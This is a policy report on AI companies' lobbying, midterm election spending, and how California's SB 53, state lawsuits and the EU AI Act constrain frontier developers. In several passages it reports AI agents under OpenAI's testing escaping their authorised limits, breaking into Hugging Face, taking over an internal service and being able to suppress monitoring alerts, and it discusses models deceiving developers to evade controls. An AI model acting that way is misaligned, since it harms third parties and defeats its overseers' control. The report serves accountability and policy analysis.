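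The clearest case of precaution is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI acted before any customer could use the model, but it did so while governments were watching and after earlier models had caused problems over the summer by ignoring such limits. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done in a quieter year.

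## Comparing public positions with lobbying and election spending

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by its own choice, but it also says that some safety rules for frontier models should be compulsory. Other companies have made similar statements. These commit a company to very little, because it can favour regulation in general and still oppose every bill that would regulate it. To find out what a company wants, an outsider can compare its general statements with four things:

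1. Its position on a particular bill, preferably in its own letter to legislators
2. The amendments it asked for, and whether it supported the bill once it got them
3. What its trade groups said about the bill, and whether the company publicly disagreed
4. Political donations by the company and, counted separately, by its executives and investors

Lobbying isn't suspicious in itself. *AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Vivek Chilukuri's warning that officials know too little about AI to regulate it well without the industry's help.

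The amount a company spends on lobbying also reveals little about what it wants. WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* reports that OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million. Companies must report these totals and list the bills their lobbyists discussed, but they don't have to say how much they spent on each subject or which side they took. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's letters and public statements show that the two companies often wanted different things.

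### OpenAI's changing position

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke licences. Eight days later, in London, he said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation. He withdrew the threat within two days.

OpenAI had been lobbying European officials since 2022. According to the Future of Life Institute, it argued that general models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless somebody adapted them for specific uses. This is a reasonable argument, since the same model can be used to write poems or screen job applicants, and the firm deploying it knows how it will be used. But a licence for the most capable models would regulate the models themselves, whatever people used them for. OpenAI may have changed its mind between 2022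 and Altman's testimony, though his remark in London suggests that it still objected to Europe's version of such regulation.

The first serious American test was California's SB 1047 in 2024, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote in a letter that frontier AI was a national security matter for the federal government, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions, and that leaving the state would not help a company because it applied to anyone doing business there.

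Preferring federal rules is reasonable, but Congress was not close to passing any, so in practice the alternative to SB 1047 was nothing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. OpenAI did not object to every state rule. In the same month as its letter, it supported a different California bill that would have required labels on AI-made content.

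OpenAI moved further from licensing in 2025. In March it proposed that the federal government override state AI laws for companies that voluntarily worked with it. In May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI, although he had proposed something close to that two years earlier. OpenAI's main reason was competition with China. That concern may be sincere, but OpenAI was asking for relief from binding state laws in exchange for joining a partnership it would have been free to leave.

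Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, mostly required disclosure. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on it, while critics say the company opposed it. OpenAI's letter to Newsom shows that the company was not neutral, even if it never formally opposed the bill. OpenAI did not ask him to veto it, but urged California to align with federal and international rules instead of adding its own, and warned that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety". It wanted California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Some of those agreements were voluntary, so a company could have met a legal duty by making a voluntary commitment.

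Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and OpenAI supported it afterwards. On 21 August 2026 the company asked California to make the law stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes this as the first such request from a major AI company. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face prompted the request. California's disclosure rules had not covered the attack because OpenAI had not released the models involved. OpenAI had also backed stronger laws in New York and Illinois. Two years before this request, it had told Wiener to leave AI regulation to the federal government. It now calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard.

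The request deserves credit because the law would bind OpenAI and concerns a gap that OpenAI's own conduct had exposed. But the company defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would count, but the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own internal service days earlier probably would not. OpenAI also made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, when a company risks little by asking for a law. Supporting a similar bill at the start of a session would be better evidence that it wants such a law.

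### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin at his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that co-sponsored the bill. He said OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. One of them, the Midas Project, said it had to list everyone it had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

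OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit to block the restructuring. Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that opposed it and whether they were coordinating with him. He called subpoenas routine in litigation, said that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers, and denied that the subpoenas were related to opposing SB 53. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them.

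Kwon's explanation plausibly accounts for a question about Encode's funding. It accounts much less well for the demand for Calvin's conversations with legislators, since a list of donors would have answered the question about Musk, or for the demands sent to groups that had taken no part in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small charity that receives such a demand has to pay lawyers to answer it, and others may decide that criticising the company is too expensive.

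Calvin responded on X to OpenAI's request in August 2026. He called its line about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", but welcomed the specific proposal because many policymakers still did not realise that a model could be dangerous before release.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's positions on bills fit its general statements better than OpenAI's do, but it has also worked to narrow those bills. In July 2024 it said it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It asked them to remove the state's power to penalise companies for poor safety practices before harm had occurred, and to drop a planned new regulator. Wiener accepted much of this, and Anthropic became more supportive of the bill. Its letter to Newsom was more favourable than any other leading company's, but Anthropic did not endorse the bill, saying it was still not certain that the benefits outweighed the costs.

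Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, but said that frontier safety rules from Congress would be better than "a patchwork of state regulations", so a company can object to a patchwork without wanting fewer rules. Jack Clark, the co-founder who led its policy work, criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act, a similar safety bill, as too broad. Supporting SB 53 also put Anthropic at little disadvantage, because it already published a safety framework and system cards, and the law would make its rivals do so too.

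The table summarises the companies' positions, mostly from the Future of Life Institute's survey.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 before signing (2025) | Overriding state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to defer to other rules | In favour |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious approval | Endorsed | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed | No letter of its own on record; a trade group opposed | Wanted federal leadership |
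| Meta | Lobbied against | No public stance | In favour |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance |

Trade groups lobby on behalf of companies such as Google and Meta. TechNet, which represents Google among others, argued that SB 53 was too broad and that the disclosures it required could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Meta opposed the RAISE Act through three groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). A company may not agree with everything its trade group says, but it pays for the group's work and can publish its own letter when it disagrees.

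Musk's record is harder to interpret. He publicly supported California's SB 1047, but xAI later sued over Colorado's AI law. The Colorado law dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so someone could consistently support SB 1047 and oppose the Colorado law. Still, xAI spent money on the lawsuit, while Musk's post on X about SB 1047 cost the company nothing.

### The campaign to override state laws

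Since 2025, much of the industry has pushed for federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. The first attempt, a provision in a budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

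In December President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that a president cannot cancel state laws by order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But pressure can work without legal authority. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI safety bill there, which it considered unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah House committee had already passed the bill without dissent, and that it then died in the state Senate. The letter shows the administration's position,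 but not what any company asked it to do.

In June, two members of the US House, one from each party, circulated a draft bill that would freeze some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers objected. A later bill from the same pair would also have blocked state rules on developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, the Democrat, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

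### Whether a patchwork is a real problem

Companies and trade groups argue that 50 states will produce 50 sets of rules. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. As an example of a conflict, its president, Matt Schruers, said at a debate on 1 December that some laws require a company to verify its users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information it would use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

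Suppose one state makes a chatbot company prove that it checked each user's age, and another forbids it to keep identity documents. The company could check a driving licence and delete the copy at once, but it would struggle to prove later that it had checked. It could keep copies only for users in the first state, but it would need to know where each user was, which is hard because people travel and disguise their location. A large company can probably manage this with enough lawyers and engineers, but a small one might leave one of the states, as Schruers warned.

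Most differences between frontier safety laws are easier to handle. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York will require a report within 72 hours from January 2027. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting to each state within 72 hours. The cost to small firms is also a weak argument against these laws, which apply to very few companies. Utah's bill, for example, reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year.

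The best argument for preemption is that one state's rules can affect people in other states who had no say in them. A company cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so if New York regulates how developers train their models, people in Texas will get a model built to New York's rules without having voted for anyone who wrote them. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied at the debate that Congress could adopt the strongest state protections as a national standard and let ordinary legal doctrine settle direct conflicts between state and federal law. A national standard would reduce the differences between states, but that doctrine does not resolve conflicts between two state laws when neither conflicts with federal law.

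The CCIA's chief economist calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it hardly measures what companies spend on complying with a patchwork of different laws.

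A company that sincerely wants one national rulebook should be willing to accept a strict one. The ten-year moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them with a federal safety standard, so the companies that supported it were asking for fewer rules, whatever they said about consistency. Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws, but it would replace them with binding federal duties. OpenAI now also says it wants a national law with mandatory safety standards. Industry can fairly object that Trahan's new version would not end the patchwork of state laws, because states could still add stricter rules. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, made the general complaint in the Guardian that companies can't lament an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

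### Company money and personal money

Two networks of super PACs also took the argument over state laws into the 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, favors light national rules. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The other, Public First, favors stricter oversight. Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action.

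Brockman and his wife gave $25 million of their own money and were expected to give another $25 million. OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In June OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it, and ten days later Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, adds that some employees then said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. Brockman's donation is good evidence of what one very senior executive was willing to support, but it would be wrong to record it as OpenAI's position on a bill.

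Anthropic's $40 million came from the company, in two donations that Anthropic (2026) says were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Public First Action may well have kept to that restriction, because it said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, only $20 million of it from Anthropic. But the restriction matters less than it appears to, since Anthropic's money can pay for educational work and leave other donors' money free for elections. Outsiders also cannot check the accounts, because this kind of non-profit does not have to name its donors. Dario Amodei personally gave a further $1 million to the super PAC network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

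Large spending totals hide divisions within the industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. That is a fair measure of the industry's wealth in politics, but it combines money from donors who were trying to defeat each other's candidates.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. The group did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

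### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June. Reports of the spending differ:

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| WKAR | More than $15 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, both sides, before the vote |
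| Sledge | $21.3 million | Both networks, for and against Bores |
| NDTV Profit | $23 million | $8 million against Bores by Leading the Future, $15 million for him by Public First |

The lowest figure is the earliest. The other two may differ because groups' own accounts include costs that federal filings put in other categories. None of the three includes every donor. For example, a separate super PAC funded by a cryptocurrency investor spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores.

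Bores lost even though his allies outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, on NDTV Profit's figures, so the result is poor evidence that the industry bought the seat. The attacks had little to do with AI safety. One early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", but others attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which has contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work.

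Leading the Future may have mainly wanted to scare other candidates away from supporting regulation. If so, the campaign partly backfired. Opposition from OpenAI's staff grew after the race, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not donate again.

### What the midterm results can show

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it supported won seats in Congress. Shortly after the election, NDTV Profit reported that two of the other races were still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Federal committees had until 3 December to report what they raised and spent up to 23 November, so exact totals should come from those filings. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Leading the Future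 mostly passes its money to two other super PACs, one for each party, which then buy the advertisements. Adding the three groups' spending together would therefore count much of the same money twice.

The success rates of 85% and 59% can't be compared because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates who were certain to win and lost all eight of its close races would still have a success rate of 83%. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites Wired's finding that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. One was Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina despite at least $2 million in support.

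Public First's results should be read with similar caution. Its winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, but he ran in heavily Democratic San Francisco. The election was also a Democratic landslide, which hurt Republicans in close races regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Koltai found that the networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Both networks supported Trump's allies in some places and his opponents in others.

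Winning candidates may not do what their backers hoped, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

Still, a group needs fewer allies to block a law than to pass one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56 in January.

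## What regulators can enforce

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, so the companies' main legal duties in the United States come from the states. California acted first with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 after the state Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The law lets the attorney general punish a company for breaking its own safety promises, but gives him much less power over a company that does something dangerous without breaking a promise. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he cited two laws on the first page of his complaint, both much older than SB 53.

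### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's statute *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Each framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company decides what to write on each topic. The state does not set the thresholds or specify a level of danger at which a company must stop.

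The company must then follow its framework, because the law requires it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. Suppose a framework states that outside experts will check every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Before 2026, a company that skipped the check risked bad publicity. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, as O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) explains.

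But the company can also change its promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic was able to withdraw its pause pledge in February 2026 without breaking SB 53 because it published the new policy with its reasons. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate. For this reason, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, said the law sets a low floor.

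A company must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model available to the public, and a company that did this today would probably break the law. It might still argue that its release was "experimental" and so covered by the law's exemption for releases mainly for evaluation.

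Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office will send legislators and the governor a yearly summary that leaves out the companies' names, so voters may learn that a serious incident happened without learning which company caused it.

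A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also tell the truth about whether it is following its framework. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Companies can redact documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years, which gives investigators something to compare with the public version.

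Unlike a meat plant, an AI company has no government inspector who routinely checks its plan and records. Under SB 53, the state depends mostly on what companies publish, what they report about themselves, and what employees or outsiders notice.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the rules

The Next Web reported that SB 53's disclosure rules had not covered the attack because OpenAI had not released the models involved. A developer must publish a risk report only when it makes a model available to others, so OpenAI did not owe the public a report before testing an unreleased model. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

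The lack of a release doesn't fully explain why the attack was not a reportable incident, however. SB 53's reporting duty applies to any of a developer's frontier models, and the state's reporting form must ask whether the incident involved internal use. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also describes only one of the two models under test as unreleased. The bigger obstacle is the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

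- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nothing suggests damage on that scale. An AI agent could break into a company and cause $100 million in damage without the incident falling into any of the first three categories.

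Only the fourth category might have applied. It excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could attack software rather than whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion might not have protected it. But the state would still have had to show that the agents used deception against OpenAI and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely, so a company could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report.

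This result is odd for a law that lists "evading the control of its frontier developer" among the ways a catastrophe could happen. Legislators wanted to avoid flooding officials with trivial reports, but regulators usually learn most from failures that did not kill anyone. OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap.

### The Midas Project's two complaints

SB 53 had its first public test about five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it has used since 2023. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

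OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

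A court can now reject OpenAI's reading of the framework, which would have been final if the framework had been purely voluntary. The good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework. But the attorney general has to bring the case first. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The second complaint is easier to check. In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would then assign the model to one of three tiers for each risk, with different safeguards for each tier.

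Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

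That reply doesn't explain where the tiers are. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, since promising to assess a model doesn't necessarily mean promising to publish the result. But SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks and of the results. On the public evidence, the September complaint looks considerably stronger than the February one, which depends on how to read an ambiguous sentence. But it is still an allegation by a group OpenAI has fought in court, and Bonta does not appear to have announced a penalty over either complaint.

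### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. He was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first case by a state over the cyberattacks.

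California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The first of its two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its users and the public about how safely it tests models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

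The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a condition that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that careless tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society.

Neither claim requires a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. This may be why Bonta chose the older laws for a case about break-ins that injured nobody.

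No court has ruled on any of it. OpenAI has acknowledged some of the underlying facts, but Bonta still has to prove the allegations that would make it liable:

| Subject | OpenAI's position | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack | Its agents carried out the attack, and it missed earlier warnings | The attack was "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards |
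| Other incidents | It told Bonta's office of more than 80 losses of control during testing, according to the complaint | The known attacks may be a small part of the total |
| Statements about safety | It takes misaligned behaviour seriously and has published detailed reports | It promised strong monitoring and secure test environments, but broke its own internal policies |
| The investigation | It has engaged constructively | It withheld detailed information and sent mostly public material and redacted messages |

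Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control reported by OpenAI, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been serious and others trivial, but outsiders can't tell which until OpenAI describes them.

The complaint also simplifies how OpenAI found out that it had lost control of its agents. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned this only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Hugging Face did announce the break-in first, but according to OpenAI's published account, OpenAI's own investigation then linked the attack to its agents. A court will have to settle such details, which matter to the charge of poor monitoring, though OpenAI was slow to find out in either version.

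The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property obtained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants each defendant to pay up to $2,500 per violation. An order on testing could matter more than the money, because a judge could punish OpenAI for violating it. But the judge would have to define "safely" for a technology without settled standards, and would probably need outside experts to check compliance.

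Public nuisance law has had mixed results against large companies. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against three former makers of lead paint, which later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it did not want to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. California's claim against OpenAI avoids part of that objection because it concerns what OpenAI did in its own testing, not what customers did with a product it sold.

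OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. He listed the company's reforms since July, including stronger safeguards and independent reports. Agents from other companies have also escaped their limits, but that does not excuse any violation by OpenAI. The complaint concerns what OpenAI knew and told the public, which could differ from its rivals' conduct.

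Days earlier, four non-profits had brought a broader case under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, and seeks court orders rather than damages. Private groups have a harder task than Bonta because they must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge.

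Bonta's case may also discourage other companies from disclosing problems. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that he cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Bonta could reduce the risk that companies publish less by seeking smaller penalties for problems they reported promptly and larger ones for those they concealed, much as aviation regulators treat pilots who report their own mistakes.

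Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is some evidence against the claim that wealthy AI companies have captured their regulators, because he sued even though California benefits from investment in the industry. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus.

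### Other states and federal agencies

Other states have mostly sued over what ChatGPT tells its users. Florida filed the first of these suits on 1 June. It accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman personally of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings while marketing ChatGPT to children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

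In October, eight states with attorneys general from both parties filed their own lawsuits, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. Several attorneys general are also investigating the break-ins. These cases are unproven too, but they show that states can act under ordinary consumer law without waiting for an AI statute.

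The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation does not itself establish that any of them broke the law. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of this ban. It usually obtains an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating a 2012 privacy order.

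Federal law doesn't require AI companies to get an agency's approval before releasing a frontier model, though it does require aircraft makers to get approval before selling an airliner. Officials who want to delay or change a release rely mostly on persuasion, government contracts and export controls. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute test major models before release, but the agreements did not give the institute a veto. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, just before companies had to comply. Informal pressure may still work on a company that wants government business, but the public can't easily tell what officials asked for or why the company agreed.

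### What the European Union can do

The EU has much stronger powers. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

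The Commission can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a company to fix a problem, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This gives Europe a power close to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, although a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before selling a model. The powers were only four months old in early December, so a lack of fines didn't prove much. They also have a gap similar to California's, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission might therefore struggle to punish a break-in by a model that a company had never released.

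### New York and the bills in Congress

New York's RAISE Act will soon add a second set of American rules for frontier developers, and members of Congress are considering several more.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
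| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 | Would bar companies from releasing advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme; fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Audit proposal described by Reuters | Under debate | Would require independent security audits of the most powerful models |
| Lori Trahan's House bill | Under revision, without her Republican co-author's agreement | Would let stricter state laws survive in its latest version |
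| Anthropic's draft | Early draft shared with members of Congress | Would require regular outside reviews and public reporting, and override some state laws |

Any federal bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The biggest difference between the Risk Evaluation Act and SB 53 is that the Act's penalty grows every day. A company that released a model in breach of the Act and left the model on sale for 90 days would owe at least $90 million. Under SB 53, the attorney general and the company would probably argue over whether the same conduct was one violation or many.

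### Whether the penalties are large enough

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the breach. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by skipping a required test and has a 20% chance of being fined. A $10 million fine would cost it only $2 million on average, so it would still profit from skipping the test. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed $50 million ($10 million divided by 0.2), or $200 million if the chance were only 5%.

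Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The figure is uncertain, but the comparison would look much the same if it were wrong by half:

| Maximum penalty | Compared with $70 billion a year | Largest gain it would cancel out at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | About 7.5 minutes of revenue | $200,000 |
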